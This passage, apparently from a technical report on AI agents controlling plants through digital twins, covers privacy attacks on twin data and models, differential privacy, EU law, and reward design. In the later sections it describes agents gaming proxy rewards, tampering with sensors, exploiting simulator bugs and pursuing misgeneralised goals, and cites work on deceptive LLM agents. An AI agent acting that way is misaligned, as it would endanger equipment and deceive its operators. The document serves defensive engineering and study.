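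Yilmaz and Siraj also proposed a defence in which the meter subtracts a small, calculated amount from one reading and adds it to the next, so the bill stays correct. In the four homes with summer data, tiny changes reduced the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.57. But an attacker who adds up each pair of readings gets the true total for those two seconds, which would probably reveal occupancy almost as well as the original readings. The researchers designed the changes using the same network they wanted to mislead, and left tests against an unknown model for future work.

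### Leaks through the trained model

A twin's learned model can reveal information about its training data even if the operator deletes the raw readings after training and shares only the model. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model to reconstruct the data or find general patterns in it.

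Membership inference works because models tend to fit their training data better than new data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the usual method. The attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data the attacker controls. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs for records that were in their training data from those for records that weren't, and applies it to the target's outputs.

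*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson et al., 2025) tests several such attacks on forecasting models, which a twin might use to predict demand. One dataset covered the electricity use of 370 Portuguese customers. In each of five runs, the researchers picked 100 customers at random, trained a model on data from 20 of them and kept another 20 for comparison. The model used 100 hours of readings to predict the next 20 hours. The attacker could query the model and knew its design, but couldn't see its internal values.

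When given all of a customer's readings, the best attack identified 73% of the customers in the training set with no false positives. On a model trained on hospital patients' brain-wave recordings, it identified every patient. The attacks did far worse with single records, and the best one found only 6.7% of the electricity training records at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An operator who tests a twin one record at a time could therefore badly underestimate the risk to people who contributed thousands of records.

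The 73% figure depends on the generous assumption that the attacker could train shadow models on data from the same customers. With only other customers' data, the best result fell to 13%. The groups were also small, and results varied widely between runs. Many of the customers were probably businesses. Johansson and colleagues call them households but excluded any with a stated average below 200 kW, which is far more than an ordinary home uses.

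Membership matters more in some datasets than in others. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the attacker must already know something about the person, and that detecting membership doesn't by itself prove a privacy risk. Few people would mind if a stranger learned they were customers of the local power company, but if every record in the training set came from a cancer patient, membership would reveal a diagnosis. The attack in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) identifies which groups of patients a clinical model learned from, and such a group might represent one hospital or a rare type of cancer.

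That paper also warns that simple, transparent models can be the most exposed, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from them with a direct calculation. This is a problem for twin designers, who often prefer simple models because engineers can check them. An attacker may also want a factory's best process settings rather than its training records. A competitor could ask the twin for the predicted yield at many temperatures and find the best one without seeing the factory's settings.

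Publishing simulated records in place of real ones reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. *TWIN-GPT* (2024) used a language model to create simulated patients for clinical trials. An attacker who already held some of the real patients' records could recognise about 20% of them from the simulated data. This figure doesn't count false matches. The paper suggests that the model may have copied real patients too closely, which is a risk for any twin that aims for high fidelity.

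### Leaks through an agent

A language-model agent can leak information even if it has no access to individual readings. Suppose an agent is allowed to ask the twin for the total power use of any large group of homes. It asks about 1,000 homes and gets 1,500.0 kW, then asks about the same group without one home and gets 1,497.8 kW. The difference, 2.2 kW, is the missing home's power use. The agent might do this for a good reason, such as finding the cause of a voltage drop, and then include the figure in a report to a contractor.

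A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, since both groups are large. The software has to check how each new query overlaps with earlier ones from any agent, because two agents could each ask one of the questions and share the answers. Offering a fixed list of totals that never overlap in a revealing way is simpler, but then the agent can't investigate an unexpected problem as freely.

An agent's actions can also reveal information. For example, anyone who can see a heating agent's setpoints can work out when the occupants are likely to come home. If the language model runs on an outside company's servers, every reading in its input also leaves the site, even if the agent's output doesn't include it. The operator can avoid this by running the model locally, or limit it by removing sensitive readings before sending anything out. An agent that can read detailed data also shouldn't be able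 to send messages outside the organisation without a check.

### The conflict with control

Coarser data make homes harder to identify but make the twin less useful. When Voyez and colleagues rounded the half-hourly readings to the nearest 100 W, seven consecutive readings still singled out 40% of homes. Rounding to the nearest 1 kW reduced this to about 0.5%, or some 12,500 homes. But the average reading was 725 W, so this much rounding removes most of the useful detail. An agent balancing a local grid couldn't tell a home using 600 W from one using 1,400 W, because both would appear as 1 kW.

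Delaying data similarly limits its use, since yesterday's readings may be fine for a researcher but are useless to an agent that has to act within five minutes. According to *Control and Optimisation of Power Grids Using Smart Meter Data*, adding noise prevents a grid operator from monitoring the network precisely and reacting quickly. Noise can also hide tampering, since a false reading is hard to notice if it is smaller than the usual noise.

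Another option is to change the power a home actually draws from the grid. A home battery can charge and discharge so that the meter readings no longer show when someone switches on an oven. The readings stay accurate for the grid, but the home needs a battery, and the altered pattern makes its demand harder to forecast.

Giving different recipients different versions of the data reduces the conflict between privacy and accurate control. A local controller can use exact readings while an outside analyst gets delayed or noisy totals. Safety interlocks should always use exact readings, because noise added for privacy could delay a shutdown or cause an unnecessary one.

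### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one home from a published result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one home's reading. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, changing one home's reading can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. If an observer thinks a home is equally likely to be empty or occupied, seeing a result that uses one reading from that home can raise their confidence in either possibility to at most 62%, even if they know every other home's reading.

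One way to achieve this is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. The scale of the noise is the most that one home can change the result, divided by ε. Suppose a utility wants the total power use of 1,000 homes that average 1.5 kW (all figures here are invented). Before adding up the readings, its software raises any below 1 kW to 1 kW and lowers any above 2 kW to 2 kW. One home can then change the total by at most 1 kW. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 kW and a standard deviation of about 2.8 kW.

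If the utility adds this noise once, to the 1,500 kW total, the typical error is only about 0.2%, but the utility sees every home's true reading. If each home adds its own noise before sending its reading, nobody else needs to see the true one. The 1,000 errors partly cancel, but their combined standard deviation is still about 89 kW, or 6% of the total. *Efficient Data Aggregation in Smart Grids* describes a system in which each meter randomly alters its readings before a gateway combines them for the control centre.

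Limiting the readings can cause a larger error than the noise does. If 50 homes charging cars use 7 kW each, the software counts them as 2 kW each, and the total is 250 kW too low. A range from 0 to 8 kW would fix this but need eight times as much noise. If the utility added the noise once, its standard deviation would be about 23 kW, or 1.5% of the total.

A control loop also needs new readings constantly, and each one weakens the privacy guarantee. Under simple composition, the ε values add up, so 96 quarter-hourly totals at ε = 0.5 give a daily ε of 48. A result could then be about 7 × 10²⁰ times as likely with one set of readings from a home as with another, which is too high a limit to be useful. Tighter accounting methods give a lower daily ε, but it is still far above 0.5. To keep the daily ε at 0.5 under simple composition, the utility would have to add noise with a standard deviation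 of about 272 kW to each quarter-hourly total, or 18% of its value. If every home added its own noise instead, the error would be nearly six times the total.

Voyez and colleagues describe the same difficulty with meter records that never end, where the noise has to grow with the amount of data about each home, so differential privacy is better suited to a monthly report than to a live control signal. If an agent could ask for the same total 100 times and get fresh noise each time, averaging the answers would reduce the noise from 2.8 kW to 0.28 kW. The software should therefore return the first answer again or count every new one against a fixed limit.

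Engineers can also train a model with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and adds noise to the training steps. Johansson and colleagues tried this on the electricity data. With their strongest noise setting, the best attack found 3.3% of the training records instead of 7.1%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but the average forecast error rose by 19%. They tested this defence only against attacks on single records, so the result doesn't show how well it would protect a customer with thousands of records.

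### Choosing what to share

The main alternatives to adding noise protect different things, and operators often need more than one of them.

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Anything the operator never collects or has already deleted | Whatever the controller still needs |
| Aggregation | Individual readings, if the groups are large enough | Unusual homes, and differences between overlapping totals |
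| Local processing | Raw readings, which stay in the home or plant | Results sent elsewhere, and readings on a stolen or hacked device |
| Federated learning | Raw readings during joint training | Model updates and the finished model |
| Query limits on agents | Data outside the permitted questions | Permitted answers that agents combine or pass on |

Data minimisation means collecting only the data a task needs. *Quantifying the Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in the Smart Grid* (2014) proposes working out what is needed by modelling how the frequency of readings affects the grid's performance. The operator of a heating twin could run the controller in simulation with readings every 1, 5 and 15 minutes, then choose the longest interval that keeps rooms comfortable. Months later, however, those readings may be too sparse for an engineer to find out why the twin has drifted.

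Aggregation can preserve a lot of useful information. In *Inferring the Hidden*, Radovanovic, Delgado Fernandez and colleagues put London homes with similar electricity use into groups of 5 to 200 and replaced each home's readings with the group average. Forecasts of the next day's use lost at most 14% of their accuracy. But an attacker with a home's original readings could pick out its group up to 80 times as often as by guessing. If there were 1,000 groups, guessing would be right 0.1% of the time and the attack up to 8% of the time. The risk was greatest in small groups.

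Local processing interferes least with control because the controller can use exact readings without sending them anywhere. A heating agent could run on a small computer in the home and send the utility only a daily total. But the utility would have less information for diagnosing faults, and someone would have to keep thousands of small computers secure.

In federated learning, each site trains a shared model on its own data and sends only its model updates to a central server. Those updates can reveal the data used to compute them. *TS-Inverse* (2025) shows that a server could follow the rules of the system and still reconstruct customers' electricity readings from their updates. Cryptography can ensure that the server sees only the sum of many updates, which makes reconstruction much harder. It doesn't prevent membership inference, in which an attacker uses the finished model to infer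 whether a particular record was in the training data.

### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about an identifiable person, which, as Radovanovic and colleagues note, includes smart-meter data. A chiller's pump speeds are usually not covered, but door-entry records and maintenance notes that name a technician are. Data with the names removed is still covered if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) connects this test to trained models and measures risk by how many training records an attacker can identify with very few false alarms.

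The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data carries the main responsibility. (The GDPR calls it the "controller", which here does not mean the software that runs the plant.) It needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract with the person. It must collect no more data than the purpose requires, delete them when it no longer needs them, keep them secure and tell people how it uses them. It must also build data protection into the design and assess the impact before any high-risk processing. If a breach puts people at risk, the organisation must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours. Health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent, so the rules are stricter for a patient's twin than for a heating system's.

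The GDPR doesn't require differential privacy or set a value for ε. It does give people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, but that right is difficult to apply to a twin. Deleting someone's readings from the archive doesn't remove their influence from a model already trained on them, so the operator may have to retrain the model.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers data from connected products such as chillers, meters and vehicles. The user of a product, which can be a company, has a right to the data the product generates and can have them sent to others, such as an independent repair firm. A data-centre operator can therefore ask a chiller's manufacturer for the readings its twin needs. Products that go on sale after 12 September 2026 must make these data accessible by design. The manufacturer may use non-personal readings only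 under a contract with the operator, and must not use them to learn about the operator's production methods in a way that harms the operator's commercial position.

A company that supplies a twin as a service may have to share data as well as receive it. The Act covers raw readings and readings with basic processing, but generally not conclusions that took substantial further investment to produce. A measured water temperature is covered, while the twin's prediction of when a pump will fail probably isn't. A company that holds trade secrets can demand confidentiality measures before it shares the data, and can withhold the data if the recipient doesn't agree to those measures. It can refuse outright only in exceptional cases where serious economic damage is highly likely. The parties can also restrict sharing that would undermine a product's security and seriously endanger people.

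The Data Act doesn't override the GDPR. A landlord who owns a building's smart heating system still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to get tenants' personal data. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025, so operators need to check the current text before relying on an exception.

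## Setting the agent's goal and finding where it exploits the twin

A cooling agent can overheat a data hall even when every reading is correct and nobody has tampered with the loop. Its reward may leave out something the operators want, so the agent pursues the incomplete goal it was given. The reward may be right but the twin inaccurate, so a dangerous setting scored well in training. Or training may have produced a policy that pursues something other than its reward, which nobody notices until conditions change.

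From the control room, each of these faults can look like the same hot rack, but they need different repairs. A more accurate twin won't correct a bad reward, and may make the agent better at the wrong task.

| Fault | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy goal omits something wanted | The reward is high in the twin and on the plant, but staff object to the results | Take measurements that the reward leaves out, and check whether the reward ranks recorded days as the staff would |
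| The goal is correct but the twin is wrong | The policy scores much better in the twin than on the plant | Run the policy in both under the same weather and server load, and compare the gap with the old controller's |
| The learned goal departs from the one trained | The policy does well in familiar conditions, then acts competently towards some other end in new ones | In a twin known to be accurate, separate conditions that always occurred together in training |

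It makes sense to compare the twin with the plant first, because an inaccurate twin can spoil the test for a learned goal. A twin that overestimates every controller's score by two points has an ordinary bias. But if it overestimates the old controller's score by half a point and the new agent's by six, the agent is probably exploiting an error in the twin.

### Writing the cooling reward

A simple reward for the cooling loop is

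reward = −E − w × max(0, T − 27),

where E is the energy use in a five-minute step, in kilowatt-hours, T is the highest server inlet temperature that any sensor reports, in °C, and w is the penalty for each degree above the limit. The table shows, with invented numbers, what happens if the agent slows the fans to save 2 kWh a step.

| Situation | Energy | Highest reading | Reward with w = 0.5 | Reward with w = 2 |
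|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fans | 20 kWh | 26 °C | −20 | −20 |
| Slow fans, hot rack has a sensor | 18 kWh | 29 °C | −19 | −22 |
| Slow fans, hot rack has no sensor | 18 kWh | 26 °C | −18 | −18 |

With w = 0.5, overheating raises the agent's score, because the agent saves 2 kWh and loses only 1 to the penalty. With any w above 1, overheating lowers the score. But if the hot rack has no sensor, running the fans slowly gives the best score at every value of w. The operator could install a sensor or add the twin's estimate of the missing temperature to the reward, though the agent could then exploit errors in that estimate. Lowering the temperature limit for the measured racks would leave a margin for the others, but it would require extra cooling every day.

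The break-even weight is the limit's shadow price, the extra cost of tightening the limit by one degree. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the weight in simulated commercial buildings. Their controller used a model of each zone to choose the cheapest heating and cooling settings every five minutes. When the weight on leaving the comfort range was large enough, the controller performed almost exactly as it did with a hard limit. A weight of 3,000 watts per degree cut energy and carbon costs by 3% but made the comfort loss about six times as large. At 1,000, the controller largely stopped maintaining comfort, and its overall score was nearly 17 times worse.

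The right weight also differed between buildings. Of the penalty weights, 10,000 did best on the 30 training scenarios, slightly better than the hard limit. On 48 new buildings, it was 3.9% worse than the hard limit on average and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, but no different in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. A cooling operator who copies a weight from another site, or tunes one in spring, could find it too low in a heatwave.

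A penalty can work better than a hard limit when comfort matters little. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with comfort weighted a hundredth as much, the best penalty beat the hard limit by 28%. A penalty suits an empty corridor, where cooling to the last half-degree wastes energy. A contractual limit on server temperature usually matters more than the energy needed to meet it, so a hard limit is better there, provided a model can predict which actions will respect it.

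Even a high enough weight doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to respect the limit. In separate tests by Chen and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning agent with a fixed penalty never learned to, even with a weight about four times their estimate of the shadow price. An agent whose weight rose automatically while average violations were too high did better with long training. Each method had only two or three training runs. The automatic method also controls only average violations, so it can permit a brief but serious one. If a cooling agent may exceed the limit by an average of 0.1 °C over 30 days, it could use up that allowance by spending six hours 12 °C above the limit.

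The shape of the penalty also matters. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the chilled-water valves in hotel air-conditioning units. Its comfort penalty stops growing once the temperature is 2 °C from the target. In one simulated training run, the policy spent 11% to 51% of its steps beyond that point, where further warming added no penalty and the reward did not guide the policy back toward the target. The team also rejected a bonus for using less energy than a set amount, because the policy could earn it by keeping the valve closed while the room overheated. With the weights they chose, the discomfort penalty is at most 0.4 per step, so a bonus larger than that would outweigh it however hot the room became.

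Rewards for power-grid agents have similar hand-set numbers. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists one reward that subtracts 200 if the simulated grid fails and 50 times the overload on each line. A 10% overload on one line subtracts 5 per step, so 40 such steps carry the same penalty as a total failure. On those two terms alone and without discounting, an agent facing a longer overload would score better by letting the grid fail. An engineer can check a reward for trade-offs like this in a few minutes with a calculator, without using a twin.

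### The 2022 experiments on misspecified rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of proxy goals. It tested nine of them by training agents in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and an Atari game, then scoring the results against a separate "true" goal. Some proxies included the right aims but weighted them wrongly, as the cooling reward does when w = 0.5. Others measured the right thing over too small an area, as happens when a rack has no sensor. A third kind replaced one measure with another, as a cooling reward would if it used a hall's average temperature instead of the temperature of its hottest rack.

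In the traffic simulation, an agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true goal was to keep commutes short, with a penalty for hard acceleration, but one proxy rewarded high average speed. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because most of the traffic was already on the highway and no longer had to make room, but the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations.

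The glucose agent decided every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true goal was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more, even after subtracting the savings from fewer emergency visits at $1,350 each. Whether this is a failure depends on the patient's goal. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but one who mainly wants to avoid an emergency would prefer the larger network.

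With five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true goal. In four of those cases, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size, so the results from smaller networks didn't predict the change. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely also lowered the true score, while the proxy score stayed about the same. An operator who gives a cooling agent a larger network or finer control of the fans should therefore repeat the tests, even if the reward hasn't changed.

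In most of these simulations, the proxy and true scores were positively correlated, including several where the agent did badly on the true goal. Historical records can therefore make a poor proxy look reliable. Under an old cooling controller, the highest sensor reading and the temperature of the hottest rack may rise and fall together for years. A new agent can end that correlation by directing cold air to the racks that have sensors.

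Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could flag a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one. The best detector varied by task, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.89 on each of the five tasks, where guessing would score 0.5. Every detector scored below 0.60 on at least one task. The comparison can't tell whether a difference is harmful, and a better policy will also differ from the trusted one. It is still useful for choosing which of an agent's decisions a cooling engineer should look at first.

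### Repairing a reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a way to correct a proxy reward without writing a new one from scratch. It uses benchmarks from the 2022 study. A person compares pairs of runs, usually one from the agent and one from a reference policy, and software learns a correction to add to the original reward. Where the person's preference conflicts with that reward, the software tends to lower the score of the worse run and leave the better run's score alone, because harmful reward errors usually make bad behaviour look good.

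Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that this matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But in their experiments, a formula based on the true goal made the choices instead of people. It picks the run with the higher true score 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1. Real operators can only judge what they see, so if neither the sensors nor the twin shows the hot rack, a day with slow fans will look better to them too.

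An agent may also learn to interfere with measurements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives simulated robots a bonus for corrupting a sensor. In one task, an arm has to reach a target, and random movements rarely uncover the bonus. A standard learning method found it consistently once a target fell by chance in the region where tampering was possible. A cooling agent might similarly learn to produce the desired thermometer reading by chilling the air around the thermometer, and a test that never creates the opportunity would miss this.

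The paper's remedy rejects some experience before the agent learns from it. On a simulated running robot, the average result was slightly below that of an agent trained without the bonus, though the difference was within the margin of error. The method may have lowered the result by also rejecting legitimate experience.

### How an agent exploits the twin

An agent can exploit an error in the twin without recognising it. Training favours actions that score well, and an error can make a poor action score as well as a good one. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving without shooting. Some found a bug that held their plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. A cooling system's twin might have a similar bug if its airflow calculation failed at very low fan speeds and returned the previous temperature.

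A twin built from records can also confuse cause and effect. Ali and colleagues had no physics simulator for their hotels, so their first model predicted each outcome from the seven most similar moments in the building's log. In the log, valves were open when rooms were hot because the old controller had opened them. On some units, the model reproduced that pattern instead of the cooling effect of an open valve. On 26 of 45 units, it predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data.

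Testing such a model against more of the same records may not reveal the problem, because the records contain the same pattern. A better check is to open one valve in the twin, hold everything else constant and see whether the room cools and energy use rises. Engineers can run this check on every valve and fan before training starts.

During training, developers can also periodically score the policy in a second model with a different structure. If the policy's score keeps rising in the twin but falls in the second model, the agent may be exploiting the twin, and developers should measure the plant in the states where the two models' predictions differ. The second model can't be used for training, or the agent will learn to exploit its errors too.

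### Why the winning policy disappoints

Choosing the policy that scores best on the twin also tends to overstate its savings, even if no policy has learned to exploit the twin. Suppose 1,000 policies would each save exactly 2% on the plant, and the twin's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The top-scoring policy will be the one with the largest positive error, which is about 3.2 points on average, so it will appear to save about 5.2%.

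The expected excess is about 1.5 points with 10 policies, 2.5 with 100 and 3.9 with 10,000. The winner's score therefore becomes less believable as the search grows. Reinforcement learning also compares many policies within a single training run, so the number of finished candidates understates the size of the search.

A twin's errors on different policies are rarely independent, because the same flaws affect similar policies. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the winner's excess over the other policies falls to about one point. The shared error raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect the choice between policies, but it can mislead an operator about the saving.

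Selecting the top scorer still gives the operator a good policy when the policies' true savings differ. If those savings also have a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer among 1,000 policies will look about 4.6 points better than average, but the operator should expect only half that advantage, about 2.3 points.

The DCVerse team used the same twin to train its policies, remove the poor ones, choose the best and estimate the 4.09% saving. Nobody can say how much of that figure is selection error without knowing the number of candidates and the spread of the twin's errors. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a varied set of policies guarantees a choice at least as good as any single member. That is true if the operator knows each policy's real score, but the policy that scores highest in the twin may not be the best on the plant.

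To fix this, the operator needs to score the winner using something that played no part in choosing it, such as a separately built model or the plant itself. Repeated runs in the same twin average out random variation in weather and server load, but the twin's error is the same in every run.

### Remedies and their costs

Engineers can train the agent in many versions of the twin, with different chiller capacities, sensor delays and airflow. A policy that relies on one version's error will do badly in the others. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this method, called domain randomisation, to heating and cooling. Its agent uses recent measurements to infer how the current building behaves. The reward compares the agent's performance with that of a simple fixed-setpoint controller in the same simulated building, so results from easy and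 difficult buildings are comparable.

Varying the twin's settings lengthens training and often makes the policy more cautious, because control choices that suit the weakest simulated chiller may waste energy on a strong one. It also does not address an effect that every version of the twin leaves out, such as a pocket of recirculating warm air.

If several models of the same plant (an ensemble) are available, the reward can include a penalty for disagreement between their predictions. Suppose the models predict an average saving of 6% for policy A, with a spread of 3 points, and 4% for policy B, with a spread of 0.5. Subtracting the whole spread leaves A with 3% and B with 3.5%, so B ranks higher. Subtracting half of it leaves A with 4.5% and B with 3.75%, so A ranks higher. The penalty adds another weight that someone has to choose, and each extra model adds to the computing bill.

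The cautious model behind the DCVerse bound is stricter, because it treats every poorly known state as a dead end. The model discourages the agent from exploiting such states, but it can underrate a good policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, if a policy always enters a harmless but unfamiliar state after 100 steps, the bound allows its score to be too low by 37% of the possible range. An agent trained this way may never try savings that are missing from the old controller's records.

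Ali and colleagues eventually dropped their simulated model and trained on recorded plant data. An early version of the new method set valves 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller's positions. They added a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the deployed policy's action, so a 20-point difference is penalised 16 times as heavily as a 5-point one. This keeps the agent close to familiar behaviour, where the data are most reliable, but slows the search for large improvements.

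Their controller has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units in one hotel since 19 September 2026, so it has no measured comfort or energy results. Shadow data are also limited as training material because the old controller still moves the valves, so the records show the effects of its actions, not of the ones the agent would have chosen.

The most direct remedy is to let the agent act on the plant within safe limits and use the results to correct both the twin and the policy. Schena and colleagues train the twin alongside two policies. One policy learns from the twin's equations and the other by trial and error, and the better one controls the real system. If the weaker policy stops improving, it restarts as a copy of the better one. The team tested the method only in simplified simulations of a wind turbine, a flapping-wing drone and a tank of very cold liquid.

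Collecting new plant data takes time. Ali and colleagues used the errors in their model of a hotel's normal energy use to estimate how long it takes to measure a saving to within half its value, at 68% confidence. They estimate about four weeks for a 10% saving and about four months for a 5% saving. An operator can't test 1,000 policies at that rate, but could use the twin to choose three that behave differently and test those on the plant.

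### When the learned goal is different

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct and the twin is accurate. In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, agents trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin.

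The same thing could happen in a cooling loop if hot weather and heavy server load always coincided in training. The agent might learn to cool in response to load alone, then do too little on a hot night when the servers are quiet. Engineers could test for this by simulating a heatwave with light load and a cool day with heavy load. If the agent fails, they can train a new one with those cases included. If the new agent scores well, that would show that the reward and twin were adequate and that the original training conditions were the problem.

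The evidence for this fault comes only from other settings, and no one has clearly demonstrated it in plant control. Some plant failures may look similar. In the hotel trial, for example, the agent swung the valves of one type of unit between extremes, but it had never trained on that type. The swings achieved nothing in particular, so they are better evidence of a lack of skill than of a different goal.

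*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of deception, reward hacking and goals that shift during a task in language-model agents. The survey covers agents that work entirely in digital environments, and some of its concerns are about systems that don't exist yet, such as a fully autonomous agent that appears cooperative while pursuing another aim. It gives good reason to test industrial agents for these problems, but it can't show how often they would occur in a cooling agent.

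Su and colleagues argue that agents should reason about risk and check their own behaviour, because outside controls alone won't be enough. Self-checking might catch some mistakes, but an agent with the wrong goal would judge itself with the same model. Tests in the twin are also weaker evidence if a language model can tell it is in a simulation. Engineers can make the simulation harder to detect by giving the twin realistic timestamps, noise and maintenance messages, as long as the test session still has no route to the plant.

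### Several agents sharing one twin

Agents that each behave sensibly can still cause a failure together. Suppose five data halls share chillers with a capacity of 1,000 kW, and each hall normally needs 180 kW (all figures are invented). The twin forecasts a hot afternoon, and each hall's agent decides to use an extra 40 kW at noon to cool its hall in advance. If only one agent did this, the total would be 940 kW, which is safe. When all five do it, the total is 1,100 kW, which is more than the chillers can supply.

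The forecast may have been right about the weather but wrong about demand, because it left out how the agents would respond to the forecast itself. Giving each agent a different start time would avoid the peak. A shared limit on chiller load would also work, though someone would then have to decide which hall goes first. Checking each agent separately in the twin wouldn't reveal the problem, so engineers need to simulate them together.

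*TwinLoop* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a group of agents that compete for shared computers. Each vehicle in the simulation receives computing tasks and either processes them on board or sends them to one of 16 roadside servers. Each vehicle has its own agent, which tries to minimise the delay of that vehicle's tasks and doesn't coordinate with the others.

These local goals can conflict. For example, a large task takes 10 seconds on a typical vehicle's computer and about 2.9 seconds on a fast, idle server, ignoring transmission time. If ten vehicles see the same idle server and each send it a large task at once, the first three tasks finish within 8.6 seconds, but the last takes almost 29. The other seven vehicles would have finished sooner using their own computers. A reward that penalized each agent for the delay it caused others would discourage this, but the agents would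 need more information about one another.

When conditions change, TwinLoop copies the state of the vehicles and servers, along with every agent's current policy, into a twin. The agents train there for 500 simulated seconds, which takes about 20 seconds because the twin runs roughly 25 times faster than real time. TwinLoop then sends the new policies to all the vehicles, which continue learning on the road. The tests began with 45 vehicles and changed the conditions three times, first by raising the number of vehicles to 65. The table gives the average delay per task in seconds.

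| Method | Phase 1: more vehicles, heavier tasks | Phase 2: half the servers slowed, more tasks | Phase 3: servers restored, lighter tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies fixed after earlier training | 27.0 | 37.0 | 5.7 |
| Learning on the road only | 18.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Twin training once per phase | 10.2 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Twin training twice per phase | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.4 |
| Twin training four times per phase | 9.7 | 12.2 | 4.7 |

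The twin helped most just after a difficult change. In phase 2, training once in the twin improved average delay only slightly, but cut the 99th-percentile delay from 66.9 to 29.9 seconds. In the easy third phase, learning on the road alone did best. In every phase, training four times in the twin was worse than training twice, and in phases 2 and 3 it was worse than not using the twin at all. This may be because each update replaces whatever the vehicles have learned since the last one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest merging the old and new policies in future work. They give one figure for each setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

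They also tried training in three versions of the twin, with quantities such as vehicle speed and task size changed by 5%. This made little consistent difference, perhaps because the simulated city was so uniform.

The "physical" vehicles in these experiments were also simulated, with the same traffic software as the twin, and the team assumed that the twin could get a complete and consistent copy of the system. The results therefore show how fast the agents can adapt with a nearly perfect twin, but not what happens when the twin is wrong and a shared update can spread its error to every vehicle. If 65 vehicles learned separately and each had a 1% chance of acquiring a serious flaw, fewer than one would have it on average, whereas a twin error that put the same flaw into a shared update would give it to all 65.

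Updating a few vehicles first would limit the damage if the new policies fail. But these policies learned to share the servers with one another, so they may perform differently while most vehicles still use the old ones. Engineers should therefore simulate the mixed fleet as well as the fully updated one, and keep the old policies ready to restore.

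## Checking each action before it reaches the plant

A cooling agent can pass every test of its reward and its twin and still request the wrong fan speed in conditions unlike those in its training. An action gate gives the operator a chance to stop that request. The simplest gate forecasts the action's result and compares it with a limit, as DCVerse does when it simulates candidate actions in its twin. But the forecast can be wrong, and a plant that is still within its limits may already be unable to avoid exceeding them. Better checks switch to a fallback controller while that controller can still bring the plant back to safety, limit how fast a safety margin may shrink, or allow for the forecast's recent errors.

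### Switching while recovery is still possible

Runtime assurance lets an operator use a controller that nobody has proved safe by pairing it with one that engineers have verified. In the Simplex architecture, the best-known design, the unproven controller normally runs the plant, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified fallback when the plant nears an unsafe state. The two controllers use different methods because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, copies of the same software can share its design faults. The arrangement leaves the learned controller unverified but restricts its authority to conditions in which the safety argument still holds, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

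The hard part is deciding when to switch from the agent to the fallback controller. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows why it isn't always enough to simulate the agent's next few minutes and switch if the plant would break a limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fans in a data hall are already at full speed and the air is warming by 0.5 °C a minute. The only remaining remedy is colder water, which takes six minutes to arrive. At 24.4 °C, a five-minute simulation predicts 26.9 °C, just below the 27 °C limit, so the agent stays in control. But it is already too late to switch, because the air would reach 27.4 °C before the colder water arrived. The last safe moment to switch was at 24 °C.

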